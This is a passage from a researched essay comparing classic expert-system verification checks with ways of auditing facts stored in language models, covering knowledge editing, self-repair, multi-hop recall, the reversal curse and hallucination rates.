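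Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, looked for one input that would recover many old answers. They trained a short prefix on 1,000 edited facts and placed it in front of questions about 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the unedited model's top answer for 80 percent of them. A version made of ordinary text did so for 49 percent.

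They caution that this does not prove the old fact survives intact in any particular part of the network. They also found that the same prefixes raised the share of correct answers from 35.8 to 55.1 percent on models that nobody had edited, so the prefixes may work partly by improving recall in general instead of by undoing the edit.

An edit can also fail without the old answer returning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, gave edited models further training and found that some edits disappeared. In one case, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after the training the model answered "London". An auditor who only checked whether "Paris" had returned would have missed the failed edit.

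Later edits can partly restore a deleted fact too. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers deleted a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and then deleted two unrelated facts. After the later deletions, the probability of the first fact rose from about 0.01 to 0.8 percent (its negative log-probability fell from 8.91 to 4.85), still far below the roughly 95 percent it had before any deletions.

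The closest parallel to revising one copy of a rule comes from ordinary training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, then trained them further on the same sentences with a different answer. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they could accept both. The new sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and Davidson and colleagues point out that real news seldom includes one either.

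GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of this when tested on the weekly Billboard song chart. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. This may only show that the models are vague about dates, especially as Gemini 3 Flash mistakenly accepted songs from the later week about as often as songs from the earlier one. The experiment with invented facts is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the models learned and when.

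### Deleting a fact from a database

One way to avoid leftover copies is to keep facts out of the weights. A limited memory language model learns during training to look facts up in an external database, so deleting an entry should make the model forget that fact. This restores the separation Davis wanted between a knowledge base and the program that uses it.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether such deletions work by asking each question under three conditions. In the first, the entry was in the database and the model could look it up. In the second, they deleted the entry and its known aliases but left lookup on. In the third, they made the same deletions and switched lookup off. A correct answer in the third condition must come from the weights. If the model is right in the second condition but wrong in the third, something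 else in the database must have supplied the answer.

In 12,228 paired tests, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 percent of the time with lookup off. With lookup on, it still gave 0.7 percent of deleted answers when using the database released with it, and 13.6 percent when using test databases to which Raeesi and Roed had added other routes to the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model still answered correctly because another entry gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of "Government of United States".

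The 13.6 percent figure understates the problem, because the model answered only about a third of the questions on those databases correctly even with nothing deleted. Roughly two-fifths of the correct answers it could give therefore survived deletion. But the system returned the closest entry even when it was a poor match, which must have made answers more likely to survive. The study also covers only one small model, with 382 million parameters.

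Raeesi and Roed suggest storing aliases and rephrasings as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all. The designers of a rule base could do much the same by stating each fact once. Neither remedy is available for a network that holds its facts in its weights, because nobody decides how many times training stores each fact.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In a transformer, every layer adds to the residual stream, so several components can support the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how this works when a model completes a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Most of their experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They found four kinds of contribution:

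- Some attention heads read the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Others read the relation and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the end of the sentence also raise the scores of countries in general.

The model answers "Italy" because all of these mechanisms raise its score. Most of them would not be enough alone, and some raise the scores of irrelevant answers. For example, one attention head raises the score of "basketball" whenever the subject is Michael Jordan, even if the sentence is about which country he comes from.

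Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network always subtracts 1.5. Six scores 0.5, so the network accepts it, while four scores −0.5, so the network rejects it. If the network contained the test for divisibility by 2 twice, four would score 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the network would wrongly accept it. Suwa and colleagues warned about this double counting.

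Chughtai and colleagues exclude exact duplicates from their definition of additive recall, which requires the parts to make different contributions. But their mixed heads show that the contributions aren't fully independent. Earlier layers have often copied information about the Colosseum to the words "is in the country of" before such a head attends to them, so the head picks up the same information from two places.

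Double counting would have been an error in MYCIN, because experts gave each rule its own weight and a duplicate upset the total. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so it can make each contribution smaller when there are several. Later parts of the network can also correct the total. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that, although a layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads with equal weight, the MLP that follows strengthens some and weakens others. Double counting is therefore normal in an unedited network and does no harm as long as the total is right.

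An edit can upset that balance. Holmov and colleagues found that before editing, GPT-2 XL gave an average probability of 0.045 to its original answers, which it had learned from its training text. After a ROME edit, it gave the new answers an average of 0.87. One oversized signal causes this, rather than a duplicate, but the result is the one Suwa and colleagues described, where a conclusion gets more weight than the evidence justifies. In Llama 3.2, the probability also rose, but its average stayed below 0.001.

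### Parts that look redundant and are not

EVA checked whether a rule was redundant by removing it and trying to prove it from the others. The obvious equivalent for a network is to disable a component and see whether the answer stays the same. It often does, but this doesn't mean the network stored another copy of the fact.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the lost score. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new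 heads, and others call it self-repair. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and had been suggested as a cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads in models from several families and tested them on general text. They also found self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent of the effect came from a routine step in which the model rescales the residual stream. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left, so this portion of the self-repair doesn't involve any part of the network acting as a spare.

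Much of the remaining effect may not involve spares either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a signal gradually instead of removing it. They used four models that had to judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal λ from these neurons between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value for the opposite verdict. The contribution E of a later component r followed a straight line:

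E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would contribute nothing until the signal became weak. For 52 of those 68, γ_r was negative, meaning that they opposed the main neurons even in the intact model. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, so the answer survives better than expected.

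Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and judging a statement is a different task from recalling a fact. Their explanation may therefore not cover everything McGrath and colleagues saw. But it shows how a removal test can wrongly suggest that a fact is stored twice. The answer can survive the removal of one component because another component then suppresses it less.

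The definition of redundancy also fits networks badly. Removing almost any weight slightly changes some score for some prompt, so hardly anything in a network is redundant by the strict definition. If the auditor ignores small changes, nearly every fact will depend on some part that the network could lose without changing the answer, because most answers draw on several components and later layers make up for losses. A report listing all these parts would be of little use, whereas duplicates in a rule base were unusual enough to be worth checking.

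### Listing the copies before an edit

The old check is still useful for its warning that a developer may revise one copy and miss the rest. Preece and colleagues wanted developers to know where the shortcuts were so that they could update them along with the underlying rules, but didn't ask them to delete every one. An auditor can look for missed copies in a network without knowing where it stores anything, by treating each way of asking for the fact as a possible copy.

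Suppose a company has a new chief executive and somebody plans to update a model by editing it. The auditor first lists questions that could lead the model to give or confirm the old executive's name. The list includes several wordings, other languages, the company's other names and abbreviations, and yes-or-no questions about the old executive. A database extracted from the model, such as GPTKB, could supply some of the aliases. The auditor asks every question before the edit, notes which ones produce or confirm the old name, and asks them all again after the edit.

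The yes-or-no questions matter because Davidson and colleagues found that a model may name the new executive and still confirm the old one. If the model can consult a database, the auditor should ask every question with lookup on and again with it off, as Raeesi and Roed did. If an old answer appears only with lookup on, the database needs correcting, and editing the weights again would not help.

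ONCOCIN's checker could do the equivalent automatically. After a change, it rechecked only the affected rules, which it could identify because they set the same parameter in the same context. Nobody has such a grouping for a network, so the list of prompts will always be incomplete, and an auditor may not think of the ones that expose superficial edits. The auditor should also keep the list and run it again after every later edit or round of training, even one on a different subject, because the Eiffel Tower fact began to return after unrelated cuts.

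## Circular rules, dead ends and chains of recalled facts

Verification checks what rules conclude for conflict and redundancy. It also checks how rules connect, because a chain of rules can lead back to its start or stop before it reaches an answer.

### When a loop does harm

The usual example of a circular chain has two rules:

1. Anyone with a degree is a graduate.
2. Any graduate has a degree.

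Suppose an expert system must determine whether Marvin is a graduate. Working backwards, it tries rule 1, which requires him to have a degree. To establish that he has a degree, it tries rule 2, which requires him to be a graduate, so it returns to the original question.

If users can enter that somebody has a degree, that input breaks the loop and lets the system reach a conclusion. If they can enter neither statement, the system cannot establish either one. Preece and colleagues add that both rules are useful only if users can enter both statements. If users can enter only the degree, rule 2 adds nothing, because it only concludes that people have the degrees users have already entered.

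Preece and Shinghal define circularity in these terms. A conclusion H depends on itself if, for some environment E, a rule R that concludes H behaves as follows:

R cannot fire given E, but R can fire given E ∪ {H}

If users can't enter H, the system can never reach it this way. Many inference engines detect the loop and stop, which keeps the program from running forever but doesn't supply the missing answer.

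Some loops are deliberate. Stachowitz and colleagues give two rules for finding ancestors: a parent is an ancestor, and a parent's ancestor is an ancestor too. The second rule relies on the same relation it defines, but each use moves back one generation, and the first rule ends the chain. The team designed EVA to look for such a terminating rule. If a loop consists only of the rules that all humans are persons and all persons are humans, they advise developers to pick one word and delete a rule.

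Real loops can be hard to spot. COVER found one in DISPLAN, the British health care planning system, that ran through three rules:

1. Any additional service for a problem counts as one of the patient's supporting services.
2. If the patient needs extra support with mobility, an occupational therapist is an additional service.
3. If the patient's carer cannot help with a problem, and no supporting service covers it, the patient needs extra support with it.

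To apply rule 3 to mobility, DISPLAN had to establish that no service covered mobility. It therefore checked whether an occupational therapist did, which led through rules 1 and 2 back to rule 3. This loop is worse than the one about degrees because it includes a negated condition. If no service covers mobility, the rules add a therapist, but then a service does cover mobility and the reason for adding the therapist no longer holds.

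Loops also hindered the checkers. KB-Reducer could not sort looped rules into levels, and a loop could keep COVER's backward search from reaching any inputs. Preece and colleagues wrote in their 1992 survey that loops did not necessarily stop COVER, since inputs that users could supply broke most of them. But in a later survey, Preece alone wrote that COVER, like KB-Reducer, needed loops removed before it could build its environments properly. EVA listed the rules on every path to a conclusion and reported a loop if the same rule appeared twice.

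### Dead ends

A condition is a dead end if users cannot enter it and no other rule concludes it. A conclusion is unused if no rule tests for it and nobody has declared it a final answer.

Stachowitz and colleagues explain that dead-end conditions can arise when developers write the general rules first and forget to add the detailed ones that support them, or when they start with the details and later misspell a name. One misspelling can cause both anomalies. If the only rule that identifies professors misspells the word as PROFESOR, every rule that tests for PROFESSOR also has a dead-end condition, unless users can enter that value themselves.

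Some rules have conditions that can each be met alone but not together, like the NASA rule about the gyro. Such a rule can never fire, and neither can any rule that depends on its conclusion, unless the conclusion has another source.

### What a chain is in a network

Language models can also use one fact to reach another. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result, here 86, the bridge.

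Within one pass through a transformer, such a chain can't loop forever as circular rules can, because the number of layers is fixed and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The number of layers does, however, limit the chain's length. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. As the chains got longer, the number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to chain length, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

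Looped transformers, an alternative design, run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies one such model on chains of up to 25 facts. The model ran a fixed number of loops, so its computation also ended.

Circularity becomes possible again when a model writes out its reasoning. Each pass produces one token and takes the earlier tokens as input, so the model can derive A from B and, a paragraph later, B from A. A limit on output length stops the loop but, like the loop check in an inference engine, doesn't produce an answer. A fact from outside, such as a search result, could break the loop, as a user's input did in the degree example.

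### How often models complete a chain

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models that had to answer without writing any reasoning first. He chose questions whose parts have little to do with each other, like the one about Tesla, so that a model was unlikely to have memorised the final answer. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent.

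| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro received the question with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which contains no information about the question but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 percent. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning, and Greenblatt could not quite rule out that some reasoning went unreported.

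*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026), a post on Rohan Subramani's website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still fails some of them.

Greenblatt also found that chaining facts is harder than combining them side by side. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died in all 128 attempts. When asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Gemini succeeded 80 percent of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

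A wrong answer might only mean that the model lacks one of the facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, separated out the questions for which a model could answer every part correctly. Of those, Llama 3-8B correctly answered 59 percent of the two-fact questions and 41 percent of the three-fact questions. The older GPT-J answered 44 and 27 percent. These rates may overstate how often the models combine facts, since a model can sometimes get from the first name to the last without using the bridge.

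Models do worse in experiments with invented facts, which rule out that shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in additional training, but could succeed if one of the two was real. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled facts about a held-out group of invented people with up to 97 percent accuracy. They could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most set-ups they could rarely answer a single question asking for the birthday of the person's friend. These results probably understate what models can do with real facts, which appear in many contexts in their training data.

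Transformers also have difficulty chaining facts when all of them are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models the birth years of three people and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence with Bob's year of birth. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three years. They lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

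### When the second step comes too late

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training an eight-layer model on invented entities and relations. The model learned every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training examples. It learned to answer new two-step questions when the second fact had already served as the second step in other examples, but accuracy stayed near chance when that fact had appeared only by itself.

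The model had usually found the bridge by layer 5. When a question needed only one fact, it also had the final answer by layer 5, so the layers above learned only to turn a finished answer into output. A two-step question requires those upper layers to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared only by themselves. An inference engine would have the same problem if it read its rules once, from top to bottom, and the next rule it needed was further up the list.

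The researchers then gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the model in effect ran the same layers twice. It could then answer every type of two-step question in the test. Liu and colleagues report that earlier researchers had improved answers in larger models trained on ordinary text by copying vectors from later layers into earlier ones. Copying them leaves more layers for the second step, which fits the same explanation.

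*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests that the form of the bridge matters as well as its timing. It examines 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could answer, by converting vectors inside the network into scores for tokens. Where the model stated the answer, the right word was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 78 percent of the facts. Where the same word had to serve as a bridge, it was among the top ten for at most 0.1 percent in layers 8 to 26. Changing the weights to make the bridge readable, without adding any information, raised success on chains of known facts from 75 to 89 percent. But the model had completed 75 percent of those chains before the change, when the bridge was almost never readable, so it must have carried the bridge in some other form or done without it.

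Longer chains fit a step-by-step account even less well. Liu and colleagues looked for the earliest layer where they could decode each entity in a chain. On four-fact questions in Llama 3-8B, they could decode the final answer at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge at the subject's name only by layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related things at once and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. They saw no such reversal with two facts, so the explanation that the second step comes too late may hold for short chains but not for longer ones. Decoding an entity also doesn't prove that the model used it.

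In the terms of the old checks, the eight-layer model drew a conclusion that nothing used. A developer could correct the spelling of PROFESOR, but the network needs a different remedy because both facts are correct and the connection between them is missing.

### Relations that work in one direction

A rule base that states a relation in both directions, like the rules about degrees and graduates, risks a loop. Language models tend to have the opposite problem, called the reversal curse. After learning "A is B", they often can't name A when given B.

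Berglund and colleagues described the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. They could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

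GPT-4 is now an old model, but the curse persisted under ordinary training in the 2026 identity-bridge experiment. Extra training data in that experiment reduced it, and the models that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch overcame it. The curse therefore seems to come from how models usually learn rather than from a fixed limit of transformers.

The simplest remedy is to include both directions in the training data. Developers create loops this way in a rule base, but a network doesn't run that risk because a pass ends after the last layer, whatever the model has learned.

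The reversal curse can also break a chain. If the second step requires a fact in the direction the model can't recall, the model may find the bridge but fail to reach the answer. An auditor who tests the parts of a two-step question should therefore ask for each fact in the direction the chain uses.

### One graph for each prompt

CHECK's chart showed how the rules depended on each other and which rules each goal depended on. The closest equivalent for a language model is an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues made one for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an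 intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut contributed to the answer.

CHECK read every rule, so if its chart had no arrow between two rules, neither fed the other. But a missing link in an attribution graph may only mean that the model did not use the connection on this prompt, or that the graph leaves out the part of the computation containing it. The dead-end checks rely on missing links, because a conclusion is unused only if nothing anywhere uses it. Attribution graphs can't establish that, however many prompts they cover.

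In the original transformer design, a neuron whose input never becomes positive is like an expert system rule that can't fire. Researchers can find neurons that stay at zero throughout a large sample of text, but some other prompt might still activate them.

Attribution graphs are therefore a poor substitute for a dependency chart, but they can help explain a particular failure. Suppose a model knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet gets the capital of the state containing Dallas wrong. If the Texas features never become active, the first step failed. If they are active but have no effect later in the graph, the second step failed.

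An auditor without access to the weights can still ask for each fact separately and then ask the combined question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. If the model fails only when it has to answer immediately, it has both facts but can't connect them in a single pass, so adding either fact to its training data again would be the wrong repair.

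## Missing rules and gaps in what a network knows

Conflicts, redundant rules and loops all consist of rules that a checker can read. A missing rule leaves nothing to read, so a checker needs some idea of what the knowledge base ought to contain. By Preece's definition, knowledge is missing from a knowledge base K if, for some permissible inputs E, a required conclusion H does not follow:

K ∪ E ⊬ H

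Missing rules are hard to find because the existing rules don't state which conclusions are required. ONCOCIN's checker, TEIRESIAS and COVER each relied on a different assumption about which conclusions those were.

### Looking for a rule that nobody wrote

ONCOCIN's checker was built on the assumption that every combination of values in its table needed a rule, which is how it found the two missing Cytoxan doses. The same assumption makes it report missing rules for meaningless combinations. Suwa and colleagues planned to let experts declare which combinations were impossible, so that later tables could omit them.

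TEIRESIAS relied on the assumption that rules about the same topic would resemble each other. It built summaries called rule models from the existing rules. These recorded the conditions that rules on a topic usually had and which of those conditions tended to appear together. TEIRESIAS updated the models whenever an expert added a rule.

Davis illustrates the use of a rule model with the MYCIN case described earlier, where the program could not establish the category of an organism. The expert typed in the missing rule, which became Rule 383. Its conditions were that the patient had a primary infection of the bloodstream and that the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compared it with a model built from six other rules about categories. In that group, rules that mentioned both the infection and the culture site usually also mentioned the portal of entry, meaning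 where the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS reported the omission and offered to write the extra condition. When the expert agreed, it filled in the gastrointestinal tract, which was the portal of entry for the patient they were discussing. Davis notes that this guess guarantees only that the rule will work for that patient, and the right condition may be more general.

This method finds conditions missing from a newly written rule. To find whole rules that were missing, TEIRESIAS ranked its models by the number of rules behind them and the strength of those rules' conclusions. An expert could then ask where the system most needed new rules. In Davis's example, TEIRESIAS reported that only two rules could identify enterococcus. The expert had nothing to add, so the program moved on to infective endocarditis, which also had only two rules, and the expert offered another.

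Davis called this a first-order solution, because a small number of rules is weak evidence of a gap. Three or four rules may cover everything known about one subject, while a hundred may be too few for another. An attribute with no rules may not need any, since no rule could deduce a patient's name. He saw no easy way to detect incompleteness from the knowledge base alone.

Like ONCOCIN's checker, COVER generated combinations of inputs, but it used two heuristics to keep the number manageable. It combined only inputs that the existing rules related to one another. It also tested small combinations before large ones, and once it found a gap, it skipped larger combinations containing the same gap.

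The second heuristic makes reports shorter. Both of ONCOCIN's missing rules concern patients with low blood counts who are not in the first cycle after radiation. The rules differ only in whether this is the patient's first cycle of treatment, so one shorter report could cover both. But an oncologist might want different doses in those two cases and would have to notice that the report left out the treatment cycle. Preece concedes this, but answers that longer reports include conditions that don't matter, which experts then have to delete.

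The first heuristic has a more serious limit. Suppose the dose of a drug should depend on the patient's kidney function, but no rule connects the two. COVER would not try the combination, ONCOCIN's table would have no column for kidney function, and no rule model would prompt TEIRESIAS to check for it. Preece considers missing such gaps a fundamental limit of all these programs, because they examine only what is in the knowledge base and have no other information about the world.

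### Gaps that produce answers

When ONCOCIN had no rule for a patient's dose, it recommended no dose, and the physician could see that something was missing. A language model often answers even when it lacks the relevant information, so the gap appears as a wrong answer stated confidently.

A gap early in a chain of rules can also produce a wrong answer, so the contrast is not absolute. That happened in Davis's MYCIN case, where adding Rule 383 stopped the wrong conclusion and allowed another rule to identify two organisms that MYCIN had missed. A missing condition can also cause a wrong answer. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues recall a possibly apocryphal system that concluded from laboratory results that a male patient was pregnant, because its knowledge base did not specify that only women become pregnant.

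Compton and colleagues doubted that completeness checks helped much in practice. Most of the combinations a checker could list might never occur, and experts asked about cases outside their experience tended to speculate. They had the expert system issue a warning instead when a case was unlike those it had already handled:

1. For each sequence of rules that leads to a conclusion, the system keeps a record of the values it has seen for every input, or the range of values if the input is a number.
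2. When a new case follows the same sequence but has a value outside that record, the system asks an expert to check its conclusion.
3. If the conclusion is right, the system adds the new value to the record. If it is wrong, the expert adds a rule.

In an earlier trial, the group rebuilt 600 rules of a medical expert system by hand. The system warned about every error it made, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many but not all errors. One weakness is that the method checks each input separately. If the system has processed male patients and positive pregnancy tests in separate cases using the same sequence of rules, it would not warn about the first male patient with a positive test.

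Nobody can keep such a record for a language model, because it has no fixed sequences of rules to attach the record to. The model itself would have to detect when it lacks an answer, and researchers can measure how often it fails to.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, so a model does better to admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, the independent firm that runs the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate":

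hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

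The September 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The firm published the October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and the November figure in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
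| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so the comparison is not exact, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol, with only modestly higher accuracy, but GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra.

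Two models can know about the same amount while one guesses far more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer of the two, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their hallucination rates would be about 99 and 33 percent. OpenAI blames scoreboards that rank models by accuracy alone, because a lucky guess raises the score and a wrong answer counts the same as declining.

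The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. That share also depends on accuracy:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with a rate of 59 percent that answered half of all questions correctly would be wrong on about 30 percent of them. An auditor looking for gaps also needs to know which of a model's answers are guesses, and the rate does not show this.

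Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some gaps in its knowledge. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied how consistently models answer, in order to detect resellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. On questions far beyond what a model knew, it repeated its earlier answer only 39 to 45 percent of the time. But just past the edge of its knowledge, a model may give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *KBF* selected questions near that edge with stable answers, whether right or wrong, and the models repeated those answers on later attempts 84 to 93 percent of the time. These results show that an auditor can't take a consistent answer as proof that the model knows the fact, although they don't show how common stable errors are, since the selection favoured stable answers.

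### Signals that a name is familiar

A model's internal activity may reveal a gap in its knowledge that doesn't show in its answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas example, found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and features for names the model knows suppress them. This arrangement resembles ONCOCIN's default rules.

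When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's refusal, and it answered "basketball". For Michael Batkin, an invented person, the refusal remained. But when they activated the features for known answers while the model processed Batkin's name, it claimed that he played chess. This shows that the features influence whether the model answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features distinguished the two groups across all four kinds of entity. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, and strengthening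 a "known" feature made it invent facts about entities it didn't know.

An auditor with access to the weights could use such features to screen a long list of names without knowing any facts about them. If a hospital's model treated the name of a common drug as unknown, the auditor would find that gap without having to ask the model about doses. But the features only show whether the model recognizes an entity, and most gaps concern particular facts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall any of his papers. Compton's warnings have the same weakness, since each part of a case may be familiar while the combination is new.

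### Comparing similar entities

TEIRESIAS compared a rule with similar rules to find what was missing from it. An auditor could do the same with entries in a database such as GPTKB, which was extracted from a model and already sorts entities into classes. For basketball players, a program would count how often each relation appears and list the players who lack a common one, such as a team. It could also flag entries that have only one of two relations that tend to appear together, such as a date of death without a date of birth, even in a class where few entries have either.

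A triple can be absent for several reasons. In GPTKB v1.5, only about 22 percent of the people have a stated gender. Ghosh and colleagues think that GPT-4.1 mentioned gender mainly where it was relevant to why somebody was notable. The model could presumably have given it for many of the others, so the low figure mostly reflects what the model listed rather than gaps in its knowledge. A program that looked only for common relations would not report the missing genders, because the gender relation is uncommon. Other absences are correct, such as the lack of a date of death for a living person.

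The auditor therefore has to ask the model directly about each suspected gap. If the model gives the right answer, the extraction missed the fact. If it answers "I don't know", the gap is probably in the network, although models sometimes answer this way even when they contain the fact. A wrong answer also points to a gap, but the auditor needs an outside source to recognise it as wrong. GPT-4.1 most often gave a wrong answer when Ghosh and colleagues asked it for missing spouses.

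Davis mentions a shortcut from 1973 work by Carbonell and Collins, which says that if I know a lot about a subject and have never heard of an important fact about it, the fact is probably false. He thought a program would need a much better understanding of its own ignorance before it could use this rule. Extracted databases don't provide that understanding, because repeated extractions differ so much that even a long entry may omit a fact by chance.

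Counts can still show which subjects deserve attention, as TEIRESIAS's ranking did. Indians make up 18.2 percent of the world's population but only 3.6 percent of the nationality statements in GPTKB v1.5, while Americans make up 4.3 percent of the population and 31.5 percent of the statements. The database includes historical figures, and its questions were in English, so these percentages don't measure how much knowledge of India GPT-4.1 contains. But an auditor preparing the model for use in India would have good reason to test that knowledge first.

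### What a test set has covered

Gaps in the tests matter as well as gaps in the knowledge. If an expert system gets 95 percent of its test cases right, but those cases use only half the rules, the score doesn't measure the other half. In *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, Barr (1997) objected that developers usually presented such scores as if they applied to the whole rule base. In the Savoie study of GIBUS, for example, Preece and colleagues designed their largest test set to fire 46 percent of the rules.

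Barr's program, TRUBAC, drew the rule base as a network running from the inputs to the final conclusions and marked the parts that each test case used. She defined five measures of coverage, each met when the test cases together do the following:

| Measure | What the test cases must do |
|---|---|
| Each class | Reach every final conclusion |
| Each hypothesis | Reach every intermediate conclusion as well |
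| Each class, every sub-class | Reach each final conclusion by way of every intermediate conclusion that can lead to it |
| Each class, every finding | Reach each final conclusion using every input that can contribute to it |
| All edges | Use every connection in the network |

An unused part of the network may mean that the tests are missing cases, that the rules there contain an error, or that those rules aren't needed. Barr left the decision to the developer and the expert. If the tests represent real use well and the system passes them, the unused rules are probably unnecessary.

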